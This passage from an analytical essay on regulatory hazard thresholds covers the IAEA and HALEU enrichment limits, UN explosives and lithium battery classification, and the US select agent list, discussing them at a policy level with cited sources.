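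The main obstacle to lowering the values is money. Moore calls the IAEA chronically underfunded and expects any change to become a political dispute among the member states, which would have to pay for the additional inspections and admit the inspectors. If inspections rose in proportion, an eightfold reduction would mean about eight times as many inspections at the affected plants. Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries were already keeping inspections below the IAEA's goals. Lower values would have widened that gap unless governments also paid for more inspections.

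The State Department had anticipated this argument in its cable and rejected it. It said the IAEA should set goals according to the risk and use any shortfall to work out what extra staff and research it needed, rather than weaken the goals to fit current capacity. The NRC's staff replied that a goal should be achievable by foreseeable means within a reasonable time, because an impractical one could discredit the idea of numerical goals. Both positions are sensible, and a regulator could satisfy both by publishing two figures, the amount it considers dangerous and the amount its inspectors can currently detect. Because the IAEA uses a single value, it is hard for outsiders to tell how much that value reflects danger and how much it reflects the budget.

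Even a well-chosen quantity would not ensure that a diversion is detected in time to stop it. Cochran objected that the one-month goal for fresh direct-use material is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of how quickly a prepared government could convert it. He also thought both periods far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff must first report to its governing board, which may then have to go to the UN Security Council. More frequent inspections would give earlier warning, but other governments might still have too little time to act.

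### The dispute over fuel just below 20 percent

For decades the 20 percent line mattered mostly to research reactors. Now many companies want to build small power reactors that use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of the low-enriched range. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, defines HALEU as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, starts the range at 5 percent. Some designs come close to the 20 percent line, as is common when duties begin at a sharp limit. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* gives an average enrichment of 18.5 percent for TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor and 19.75 percent for Oklo's Aurora.

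In June 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the 20 percent line gives false reassurance about this fuel. They concluded that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used directly in weapons, according to *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works. They proposed keeping fuel for power reactors below 10 to 12 percent, which they said would let many designs go ahead at modest extra cost. They said that if companies kept using higher enrichments, governments should guard the fuel as strictly as plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They also asked Congress to order a new review by experts from the weapons laboratories.

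The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied in an open letter to the journal that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It considered making a weapon from such fuel extremely difficult, and impossible for some types of fuel. It also objected that the United States should not change an international definition by itself, and that the article had called for a review while already recommending its result.

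The safety record is relevant but not decisive, because it comes from research reactors. The proposed power reactors would use far more fuel, and Hafstad's cap restricted the amount a country held. The objection to acting alone is stronger, since other suppliers could keep selling fuel at just under 20 percent and the IAEA would still class it as indirect-use material. But that is a reason to seek an international agreement, and it doesn't support choosing 20 percent over 12. The United States could also strengthen security at its own reactors without asking anyone to change a definition.

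An outsider can't easily judge the technical disagreement, because publishing the calculations could help someone build a nuclear weapon. For radioactive sources, by contrast, the IAEA publishes its scenarios, dose limits and equations, so critics can check them. The Society questioned whether experts should discuss the matter in public, and deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation.

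### The promised study

Hruby (2025) responded for the NNSA that January in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*. She noted that both sides had recommended an evaluation by her agency, and wrote that it was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. She named reactor type, enrichment level, fuel quantity and fuel form as factors that affect the risk. Only enrichment determines which side of the 20 percent line a fuel falls on, but her list implies that two fuels with the same enrichment could carry quite different risks. She did not say whether the line should move.

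The Academies do not appear to have published the report by late 2026, and no one seems to have announced that the NNSA had cancelled it. Even a completed study might not settle the dispute publicly, since Hruby described her agency's earlier evaluations as largely classified.

In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) continued his case by turning to security categories, which determine how heavily an operator must guard its material. Under both American and international schemes, HALEU never enters Category I, the highest, no matter how much is in one place. Lyman proposed a quantity above which operators would have to protect it much as they protect a Category I quantity of highly enriched uranium. His proposal would keep the 20 percent line and restore something close to Hafstad's condition that material enriched to between 10 and 20 percent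 is a lesser concern only in limited amounts. However, Lyman's threshold would apply to the fuel at a site, while Hafstad's cap applied to a whole country.

A quantity rule seems a better response to the evidence than a lower enrichment line alone. A limit of 12 percent would treat a small research reactor and a large power plant alike, and give designers a new boundary to approach. A quantity rule would put the cost of extra security on the sites with the most material. It would do less about proliferation, because guards protect fuel from theft but not from diversion by the government that employs them. To address proliferation, the IAEA would have to change how it classifies or counts the material, and its member states would again have to pay for the inspections.

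In November 2025 Lyman drew on the 1977 cable in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which summarised his conclusion as an urgent need for an international review of small reactors that use fuel enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The cable is useful evidence that American officials had not regarded the 20 percent line as settled. It is weaker support for a 10 percent limit, because its drafters mentioned only unspecified practical problems with the 20 percent value and were willing to accept it.

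Meanwhile, the American government is helping to create demand for fuel that a lower limit would restrict. The GAO notes that federal laws direct the Department of Energy to support the development of advanced reactors and HALEU fuel. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the department made a third round of conditional allocations, for a nuclear-powered NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency's nonproliferation office dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU for industry. Dilution makes that uranium less useful for weapons, but it also makes the NNSA a supplier of the fuel whose risks it promised to have assessed. Every reactor designed for 19.75 percent makes a lower limit harder to adopt later.

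## Classes assigned by physical test: explosives and other dangerous goods

Regulators rely on a physical test to determine how a pallet of fireworks will behave in a fire. A laboratory burns a stack of packages and records what happens. Nobody can reliably calculate the result, because it depends on the contents, the cartons and how closely the cartons are stacked. The IAEA can calculate the dose from a radioactive source, by contrast, because the dose depends on a few quantities that physicists know well.

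Governments use these tests mainly to regulate transport. A United Nations committee of government experts writes model rules for dangerous goods such as explosives, flammable liquids and batteries, and national governments and transport agencies write them into law. Explosives are Class 1 in these rules. The *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (United Nations, 2019) describes the tests, and the results place each explosive in one of six hazard divisions, 1.1 to 1.6. The division affects how much a lorry may carry, what other cargo may travel with it and, in many countries, how far explosives must be stored from houses.

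### From substance to package

The manual works as a series of questions, and each question has one or more groups of tests, called test series.

1. Does the substance have explosive properties? In series 1, a laboratory exposes a sample to a strong shock, and to heat and flame in a closed container. If nothing reacts, the substance is not an explosive for transport purposes.
2. Is it too insensitive to belong in Class 1? Series 2 repeats the tests under milder conditions. Radnor's *UN Series Testing* (2017), the catalogue of a British test house, lists a shock test with no gap between the sample and the source of the shock for series 1, and with a 50-millimetre gap for series 2. Products that manufacturers design to explode or burn, such as fireworks, skip these first two questions.
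3. Is it too dangerous to transport? Series 3 checks whether impact, friction or heat sets off the substance. Series 4 applies to packaged goods and unpackaged articles, and includes a 12-metre drop. An explosive that fails may not travel in that form.
4. Which division does it belong to? Series 5 identifies very insensitive substances and series 7 extremely insensitive articles. Most other explosives go through series 6, which uses packages as the manufacturer would ship them.

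Series 6 has three main tests. In the single-package test, technicians set off the contents of one package and look for signs that nearly all of it exploded at once. In the stack test, they set off one package among several and see whether the explosion spreads to the others. In the external fire test, they burn a stack of packages with aluminium screens four metres away, then measure the damage to the screens and how far pieces flew.

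| Result | Division |
|---|---|
| Nearly the whole load explodes at once (a mass explosion) | 1.1 |
| No mass explosion, but fragments pierce a screen or carry more than 20 joules of energy | 1.2 |
| A fireball reaches past the screens, or burning pieces land more than 15 metres away | 1.3 |
| Smaller effects, such as burning pieces that land more than 5 metres away | 1.4 |
| Almost no effect outside the package | 1.4S, the mildest group within 1.4 |
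| A mass explosion is possible, but transport is very unlikely to cause one | 1.5 |
| Extremely insensitive articles that are very unlikely to set each other off | 1.6 |

The British safety regulator's guidance, HSE's *FAQs for conducting UN Test Series 6(c)*, allows laboratories to fuel the fire with wooden pallets or scrap wood, provided the flames engulf every package and last until every item has gone off, generally at least 30 minutes. Assessors then compare film of the fire with the criteria in the manual.

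The behaviour is a physical fact, but the committee had to choose the cut-offs of 5 and 15 metres. Manufacturers still argue over the lower end of the scale, where American makers of sporting ammunition want different criteria for 1.4S. Several authorities warned against a double standard, according to a session summary by IHMM, an American institute that certifies hazardous-materials managers.

Laboratories can also disagree about how a substance behaves. Sweden's civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, describes several such disputes in *Rapport från det 68:e mötet med FN:s subkommitté TDG* (2026), its report from the July 2026 session of the UN sub-committee on dangerous goods. China pointed out that the manual's example of calcium nitrate had given contradictory results in different tests for oxidising solids. Germany questioned data suggesting that thermites, mixtures that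 burn at very high temperatures, are not explosive, partly because the laboratories had departed from the standard methods. European chemical companies reported that they could hardly obtain the standard detonators for some screening tests, and that commercial substitutes could change the result.

### Same contents, different division

Testing the substance alone would miss two effects of packaging. A strong, tight container can trap gas and turn a fire into an explosion. A well-designed carton can keep items apart so that one does not set off the next.

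Electric detonators, the small devices that quarry workers use to set off larger charges, show the second effect. The list of dangerous goods in the United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* has three entries for them under the same name, one each in 1.1, 1.4 and 1.4S. Suppose a manufacturer packs identical detonators in three kinds of carton. The first holds them close together. In the single-package test, one detonator sets off its neighbours and nearly the whole carton explodes at once, so the package belongs in 1.1. The second carton keeps the detonators apart, so the explosion does not spread, and the fire test produces only small effects outside the carton, which puts the package in 1.4. The third contains the effects almost completely and qualifies for 1.4S, generally the only kind of explosive that airlines may carry on passenger aircraft.

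This is reasonable for transport, because carriers handle closed packages. It also gives manufacturers a reason to design safer packages. But the division describes the package under test conditions, and it may be wrong if someone removes the packaging or if a real fire differs from the one in the test.

The hazard class of some Dutch fireworks may understate their danger. Importers often pack lighter consumer fireworks in mesh, which gives them a lower hazard classification. A study led by the public administration professor René Torenvlied found that these fireworks could still explode en masse in a fire, NL Times reported. Torenvlied said that fireworks were often classified incorrectly and that the effects of a fire in a fireworks store were unpredictable. His team recommended the same instructions for every type of firework, whatever its class.

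### Enschede and the problem of scale

On 13 May 2000, a fire at the SE Fireworks depot in Enschede, in the Netherlands, led to explosions that killed 23 people, injured nearly a thousand and destroyed a residential district. Dutch investigators concluded that the company had stored more fireworks, and more powerful ones, than its permits allowed, and that many labels understated the hazard. BARPI (2009), the French environment ministry's accident office, notes that some structures on the site also had no building permit or did not comply with the one they had.

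Better labels would have solved only part of the problem, because even an accurate test result describes a small stack. When the packages are small, the external fire test needs only 0.15 cubic metres of them. A 20-foot shipping container holds about 33 cubic metres, or 220 times as much. If both loads had the same shape, the larger one would have about a sixth as much surface per cubic metre, since the cube root of 220 is about 6. Heat and gas would escape more slowly, and the steel walls would trap more of both, so fireworks that burn one after another in the open may explode together in a container.

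A test on a single product in a neat stack cannot represent the conditions in which fireworks are often stored and handled. *Hazards Associated with the Large-Scale Storage of Fireworks* (Myatt and Bale, 2011) reports that British manufacturers and retailers increasingly keep a large share of their stock in steel shipping containers, where tonnes of different types may be stored together. In November 2004, a fireworks depot in the Danish town of Kolding exploded after an accident that began while workers were unloading containers. The French ARIA accident file records that they had left pallets in groups along the route to the storage buildings.

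After Enschede, the European Union funded a research project called CHAF to study the problem. CORDIS's project summary, *Quantification and control of the hazards associated with the transport and storage*, explains that the UN scheme was the only available indicator of the danger from bulk storage, although it was developed for high explosives and munitions. Researchers from the Netherlands, Germany and Britain concentrated on fireworks in division 1.3, which should burn fiercely but not explode en masse. TNO, the Dutch partner, wanted to find the conditions in which they would do so. The team planned to develop new tests and check them against full-scale fires in steel containers and concrete buildings. In the container trials, some division 1.3 fireworks did explode en masse.

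The result means that a storage regulator cannot safely borrow a transport class without also considering the quantity and the building. The small test may still have been run well, and 1.3 may still have been the right division for a few cartons on a lorry. The Seveso II Directive, the EU law on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, had a similar weakness. Officials who met after the disaster concluded that its criteria for fireworks were inadequate and could leave out some hazardous sites, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Pyrotechnic and Explosive Substances*. They proposed an amendment to the directive.

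The UN committee took a different approach to the labels in the years after Enschede, adopting a default table that assigns each firework to a division by its type, size and flash powder content. For example, display shells 180 millimetres or more in diameter go into Division 1.1. Most smaller colour shells go into 1.3, and only those up to about 50 millimetres can go into 1.4. The exporter needs a national authority's agreement but does not have to test every product, which would be expensive for a trade with thousands of designs and few test sites.

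The table replaces a test with something close to a list. An inspector can cut open a shell and measure it, whereas a false test report is hard to detect without repeating the test. The table still depends on accurate information about the contents, and it does not address the effect of scale. Manufacturers can also still use series 6 to seek a lower division than the default, which allows the kind of packaging that the Dutch researchers criticised.

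### Ammonium nitrate: classes, lists and storage

Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, and mining companies use it to make blasting explosives. UN rules normally class the fertiliser as an oxidiser (a substance that makes other materials burn more strongly) rather than an explosive. That class fits its behaviour in ordinary transport, but a large heap can detonate in a severe fire. Two disasters show how heavily safety also depends on the rules and practices that follow classification.

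On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), also records more than 260 injuries. Between 40 and 60 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated, according to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*.

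Part of the failure was that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had left ammonium nitrate off the list of highly hazardous chemicals covered by its process safety rule, which requires companies to analyse hazards and plan for emergencies. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency's risk management rule did not cover the fertiliser either. Truthout's *Even After 2013 Texas Fertilizer Explosion, Hundreds of Communities Still at Risk* reports that in 2001 OSHA shelved a late-1990s proposal to add more chemicals to its list. The CSB recommended wider coverage in 2002, again without success.

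Another OSHA standard did apply to the West site, though few people in the industry knew about it. It covered the storage of ammonium nitrate but permitted the building's most dangerous features. It allowed wooden bins, and it required sprinklers only above 2,500 tons, more than forty times the amount that detonated. The CSB also found that OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

The Agricultural Retailers Association, a trade group, opposed adding the fertiliser to either list. According to Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, the group argued that OSHA already had the authority it needed, that the process safety rule was meant for factories, and that a dry solid did not pose the risk of an airborne release, which was the EPA's main concern. The argument about existing authority is partly right, since OSHA could have banned wooden bins without changing its list, and the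 CSB accepted a revision of the storage standard as an alternative. But OSHA had achieved little with that authority before 2013. It later responded with an inspection programme in seven states, which the CSB recorded as running for one year from October 2018 unless extended.

Beirut was a clearer failure of storage. On 4 August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at the port and killed more than 200 people. Port officials had unloaded it from a ship and left it there for almost six years. Customs and security officials knew what it was, and several had warned in writing that it was dangerous. They would have learned little from a different class or a longer list, and needed someone with the authority to move the cargo to act.

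The UN class also ignores the size of a stockpile. A bag of fertiliser and a warehouse full of it are both oxidisers, so storage rules have to deal with quantity separately. The UN has made some tests more specific to how companies ship ammonium nitrate. In December 2002 its committee added test series 8 for emulsions that manufacturers later turn into blasting explosives, as the United Nations' *Amendments to the third revised edition of the Recommendations* (2003) show. In 2026 a working group was still examining whether one of these tests, 8(d), properly assesses the material's suitability for transport in tanks.

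### Replacing an energy limit for lithium batteries

When a lithium cell overheats, it can enter thermal runaway, in which it produces heat faster than the heat can escape. The cell may release flammable gas or catch fire, and its heat can set off the cells next to it. Current UN rules require tests for vibration, short circuits and other stresses, which show whether a battery can withstand normal transport but not how severe the result would be if a cell failed.

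Special Provision 188 instead uses stored energy, measured in watt-hours (Wh), as a proxy for danger. It exempts lithium-ion cells of up to 20 Wh and batteries of up to 100 Wh from most of the dangerous goods rules, provided they have passed the standard tests. Anyone can check the watt-hour rating by reading the case, which is a large advantage over a laboratory result.

At the July 2026 session, China proposed raising the cell limit to 40 Wh. It argued that the limit dated from 2006 and no longer suited modern products. It also presented data in which cells between 2 and 50 Wh behaved similarly. No delegation supported the change at that stage. The Myndigheten för civilt försvar reports that delegates said safety should determine the limit, not the needs of the market, and that most wanted more evidence. China withdrew the proposal.

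If China's data are right, they support abandoning watt-hours as the measure more strongly than they support a limit of 40 watt-hours. Watt-hours would still be a poor proxy at a new threshold, as with pressure in the pump example. The European battery industry had earlier given the sub-committee data suggesting that the heat from a failing battery depends on its weight rather than its watt-hours.

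The sub-committee was more lenient with single-cell batteries, which are cells fitted with parts such as a case, terminals or protective electronics. Delegates first asked for more data on a proposed limit of 50 Wh, then adopted a revised text. That text keeps the 50 Wh limit, according to the *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026) by Americase, an American packaging company. The change still needs approval at the end of the committee's two-year cycle. If it passes, a 30 Wh cell will exceed the limit for cells but fall below the limit for single-cell batteries once the manufacturer adds a case and terminals.

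The energy limits also apply to each battery separately, however many travel together. PortNews' *Global liner group urges IMO to set lithium battery declaration threshold* (2026) gives the example of a container with about 4,200 laptops, which together store roughly 416 kilowatt-hours, as much as three or four electric cars. That is 99 Wh per laptop, just below the battery limit, so the shipper does not have to declare any of them as dangerous goods. A paper to the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, calls such loads "invisible and untraceable to maritime carriers".

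In September 2020 a container of battery-powered torches caught fire on the deck of the ship *X-Press Godavari* and burned for more than three days. The Maritime Executive's *WSC* reports that the container held about 7,000 kilograms of batteries and complied with the exemption. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, wants shippers to have to declare exempt batteries when a container holds more than a set amount. Five governments backed the proposal, which the IMO scheduled for discussion in September 2026. The proposal resembles the IAEA's rule for adding up radioactive sources in one place, and the case for it does not depend on how the UN classifies individual batteries.

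### Classes based on thermal runaway

Work on replacing the present system began with aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, banned shipments of loose lithium-ion batteries from passenger aircraft and limited their charge to 30 percent on cargo aircraft. In 2016 it told the UN sub-committee that airlines had no way to learn the specific hazards of each type of battery. The sub-committee set up a working group, which first met in March 2017.

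By June 2024 the group had drafted a system with nine categories, described in ICAO's *Update on the Development of a Hazard-Based Classification System for Lithium Batteries* (2024). A laboratory would force a cell into thermal runaway and record whether the reaction spread, whether anything caught fire, and how much gas and heat came out. In the worst tested category the reaction spread and there was fire, while in the mildest there was neither, nor any significant hazard from gas or heat. The ninth category was for untested batteries, which the draft treated as severely as the worst tested ones. As with the fireworks table, this default gives manufacturers a reason to pay for a test.

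Nine categories would have required dozens of new entries in the list of dangerous goods. ICAO's 2025 update reports that the group reduced them to four or five at a meeting in Shanghai in March 2025. It wanted separate entries for two chemistry groups, and for batteries shipped alone or with equipment, which made 16 entries with four categories (2 × 2 × 4) or 20 with five.

The group also decided that protective packaging would not change a battery's category, although packing instructions would still depend on the category. For explosives, by contrast, a better carton can move the same detonators from 1.1 to 1.4. Shippers could not use packaging to get a battery into a safer category, which should avoid the kind of problem that the Dutch researchers found with mesh.

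A battery's charge is harder to deal with. A battery at a low charge releases much less flammable gas, so most of the group wanted to allow it in a lower category. But the same battery could then travel under two descriptions depending on its charge, and some members doubted that companies further along the supply chain would apply them correctly. In July 2026, delegates wanted an easy way to check the charge before making it a condition.

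The proposal at that session set out four hazard types, A to D, and exempted batteries that presented little danger, which Americase counts as a fifth category, E. It had wide support, but delegates disagreed about the number of new entries and made no decision. The proposal had four UN numbers. According to Americase, the working group later agreed on 10 to 12, though some delegates still asked for more.

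The main objection to testing is its cost. MDTC, an industry group concerned with medical devices, estimated that testing would cost $25,000 to $35,000 for each battery design, or $5 million to $7 million for a company with 200 designs. With an energy limit, the company only has to read a number off the case. MDTC supported the principle but asked for simpler rules for safer batteries and more evidence on costs and benefits. That request seems fair, especially for small cells that rarely travel in bulk, but an energy limit is cheap to apply partly because it measures so little of the hazard.

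The sub-committee scheduled its next discussion for its session of 23 November to 1 December 2026, the last before the next edition of the model rules. The working group wants the old and new systems to run side by side for a long period. One suggestion is to keep the old system until at least 2032, sixteen years after ICAO raised the problem.

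## Lists drawn up by expert judgement: select agents

The United States relies on experts to weigh the medical evidence and agree on which microbes and toxins need strict control, because a laboratory can't test a virus by releasing it in a city the way it can test fireworks by burning a pallet of them. The resulting select agent list covers organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax and the toxin ricin.

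### From a plague case to a federal list

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection, a repository that supplies microbes to laboratories. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The following year Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The rules did not apply to a laboratory that already had a listed agent and never shipped it.

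Congress closed this gap after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. The USA PATRIOT Act regulated possession for the first time and barred "restricted persons", including some people with criminal records, from access to select agents, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains. A second law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, added more safeguards and required HHS to review the list at least every two years. HHS must consider four criteria, set out in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the department's latest completed revision of the list:

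- how exposure affects human health
- how contagious the agent is, and how it reaches people
- whether effective treatments and vaccines are available
- anything else the department considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps its own list for animal and plant diseases and regulates some agents jointly with HHS. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a rule from the USDA's animal and plant health service, includes a criterion that the HHS law lacks. Since 2018 the USDA has had to consider whether listing an agent would harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off.

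A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which APHIS runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit the laboratory, which must report any theft, loss or release. Some experiments need prior approval. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample is exempt if it secures the sample, reports the result and then destroys the material.

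In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The departments designated these agents as Tier 1 in 2012. Tier 1 laboratories must have tighter security, an occupational health programme and an assessment of each worker's suitability. These checks address the risk of misuse by a laboratory's own workers, which a list of organisms cannot address. The FBI had concluded that the 2001 attacker was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations in 2024, 52 percent of them registered for Tier 1 agents.

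### How experts turn criteria into a list

The 2002 law lists the factors to consider but doesn't set their weights or how severe a disease must be to qualify. HHS breaks the criteria into narrower questions, such as what share of patients die, what lasting effects survivors have and how heavy the burden on hospitals would be. A committee of federal experts reviews the evidence and advises the department.

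In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022) tested a way to make these judgements explicit and support the reviews. They scored 73 pathogens from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, using published research that specialists then checked. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance. The researchers sorted the criteria into three groups with weights of 3, 2 and 1, multiplied each score by its criterion's weight and added the results.

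Two invented pathogens and three of the criteria show how much the weights can matter:

| | Severity of illness (weight 3) | Rate of transmission (weight 2) | Lasting effects (weight 1) | Share of maximum, weighted | Share of maximum, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen X | 8 | 3 | 6 | 60% | 57% |
| Pathogen Y | 4 | 9 | 5 | 58% | 60% |

If the cutoff for the list were 59 percent, the list would include X but not Y under the weighted scores, and Y but not X under the unweighted scores. The thirteen experts did not fully agree on the weights. Ten of them ranked the fatality rate first, but its average rank was only 2.8, so the other three must have ranked it around ninth on average.

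The real scores also formed a continuum, with no sharp break between select agents and other pathogens. To find a defensible boundary, the researchers plotted the feasibility of an attack against its consequences and marked off the region where both were high. They then varied the weights thousands of times, rejecting any set that put a clearly unsuitable imaginary pathogen, such as one that does not infect people, in that region. With one grouping of the criteria, 26 pathogens fell in the region under at least 45 percent of the weightings, and only two others fell in it under any weighting.

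The results largely matched the existing list and the removals that the CDC had already made or was considering. This is weaker support than it appears, because the select agent programme had chosen the specialists who checked the scores, and they presumably knew which pathogens were on the list. Some scores also rested on very little evidence. Six pathogens had fewer than ten known human cases, and for four of them nearly all the cases were severe. The researchers changed the scoring rules to keep these cases from producing very high scores. That was probably sensible, since doctors tend to publish the worst cases of a rare disease, but it was a judgement about missing data.

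The method is still useful because a critic can see which score or weight to dispute. But it was an experiment, and HHS does not decide by formula. For example, the study put the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin outside the select agent region, although the bacterium is in Tier 1. In 2024 HHS proposed to move it out of Tier 1, and agreed that it does not meet the Tier 1 standard. But the toxin would have stayed in Tier 1, and laboratories warned that separate rules for the two would cause confusion. HHS left the bacterium in Tier 1, where it now remains more for administrative convenience than because of its danger.

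For toxins, the list also sets thresholds below which a laboratory does not have to register. HHS doubled the exempt amount for one toxin in 2024, after the Department of Homeland Security modelled how many people an attacker could harm with different quantities. The modelling is a calculation of harm, like the one behind the IAEA's D-values for radioactive sources, but the list otherwise depends on judgement.

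### An addition in a day, a removal in five years

In November 2021 the CDC added chimeric SARS viruses to the select agent list. These are laboratory-made hybrids of the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak and the one that causes COVID-19. The CDC issued an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, without first proposing it as usual. The Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2021) also announced that scientists would need the CDC's approval before creating such a virus. Laboratories that already had one had a month to report it and about three months to register.

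The public could comment only after the rule was in force. Slides from the CDC (2022) show that the rule drew three comments and that no laboratory had asked to register a chimeric virus by the following May. In March 2023 the CDC made the rule final without changing it, according to Ballotpedia's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins rule (2023)*. The rule's main purpose was to make scientists ask before doing the experiment, so the lack of registrations does not mean it was pointless.

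The ordinary COVID-19 virus is not a select agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Pillai and colleagues give a reason in their second method, a series of questions in which a single answer can rule out a pathogen. It starts by weighing the effects of regulation against public health needs. During the pandemic, strict controls on the virus would have obstructed hospitals, test makers and vaccine developers, and the virus was already widespread. The list therefore depends on more than how many people a microbe kills.

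Removing an agent takes much longer. *Brucella* bacteria mainly infect livestock and wildlife but can also make people ill. In March 2020 the CDC asked the public whether to take three species off the list. Of 335 comments, 325 supported removing at least one of them. The expert committee discussed the comments at seven meetings between June and December 2020, but HHS and the USDA did not formally propose the removal until January 2024. They published final rules that December, and the change took effect on 16 January 2025, nearly five years after the CDC first asked for comments. The law requires a review every two years but evidently does not require the agencies to reach a result promptly.

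HHS's main medical reasons were that brucellosis rarely kills people, seldom passes between them and responds to antibiotics. Researchers and ranchers added that the rules had held back work on better tests and on vaccines for cattle and bison. APHIS received two objections. One commenter wanted to wait for a vaccine and described an incident abroad in which some vets had died. APHIS replied that antibiotics are widely available in the United States and that deaths are rare. Removal from the list left the recommended laboratory precautions and the livestock eradication programme in place.

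The medical case for removal seems strong, but the evidence on misuse was thinner. HHS acknowledged that it could not yet measure whether removal would make theft or use as a weapon more likely. To support its view that the risk was minimal, it cited "recent literature" describing *Brucella* as mainly of historical significance as a weapon, but that literature was a 2006 paper. Most of the comments also came from people burdened by the rules.

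HHS does not always follow public comments, though. It moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 because the virus is often fatal and can spread between people, although nine of the ten people who commented on the plan opposed it. The change added little burden, since all eight organisations registered for Nipah already followed the Tier 1 rules for other agents.

### Where a name is a poor guide

Listing a species by name also covers its attenuated strains, which scientists often work with and which are too weak to cause serious disease. The programme therefore excludes individual strains on request. For a weakened chimeric SARS virus, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* calls for evidence that it has not caused disease and that a known genetic change explains why. Each exclusion makes the list more accurate but brings back the case-by-case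 judgement that a list is supposed to avoid.

Even a well-founded exclusion may be hard to apply. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, and HHS regulates only the more dangerous one. In 2024 the department considered naming only that branch on the list. It decided against this because common tests could not tell the two apart, and a laboratory that does not know which branch it has must treat the sample as a select agent.

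A name can also cover too little, and the CDC may take years to add a new organism to the list. Akst reported in *Cranking Up Biosecurity* that although SARS appeared in 2003, the CDC did not add the original virus until 2012, along with two recently discovered viruses, Lujo and Chapare. Modified organisms are even harder to cover by name. The chimeric virus entry covers one kind of hybrid by describing how it is made, but the CDC can't write an entry for every experiment someone might try.

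The obvious alternative is to regulate organisms by what they can do, as predicted from their genetic sequences. In 2010 a National Academies committee concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* that nobody would be able to make such predictions reliably in the foreseeable future. A pathogen's danger depends on interactions among many genes, as well as on the host and the environment. Scientists could not predict all of this from sequence even for familiar organisms.

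As a more modest use of sequences, the committee proposed a classification system that would compare a new sequence with those of known select agents and their harmless relatives, then assign it to one group or the other. This would clarify which sequences each name on the list covers, but would not measure danger. For shorter sequences linked to harmful properties, the committee suggested a "yellow flag" that would prompt a closer look without automatically triggering the select agent rules.

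The proposal was sensible given what biologists could do, but it could not identify a new threat whose sequence resembled nothing on the list. During the 2024 review, one commenter argued that a list no longer suits a world of engineered organisms and asked for a risk-based programme. HHS answered that the law requires it to keep a list, but said it might add more tiers at the next review.

### What the rules cost research

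Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that in December 2002 the CDC expected its new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. HHS now puts the cost of registration at about $29,000, based on 12 hours of staff time a week for eight months. That figure excludes guards, alarms and building work, so it is probably a small part of what a new laboratory would pay. Existing laboratories save little when a single agent leaves the list. Of the 112 organisations registered for *Brucella*, all but three also held other select agents and had to stay in the programme.

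The harm to science is harder to measure. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. Their control was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The number of papers and authors grew, and more organisations took part, although the researchers had expected the rules to drive scientists away or concentrate the work in a few institutions. However, scientists left the field at a higher rate than in the control group, and some American anthrax researchers collaborated less with colleagues abroad.

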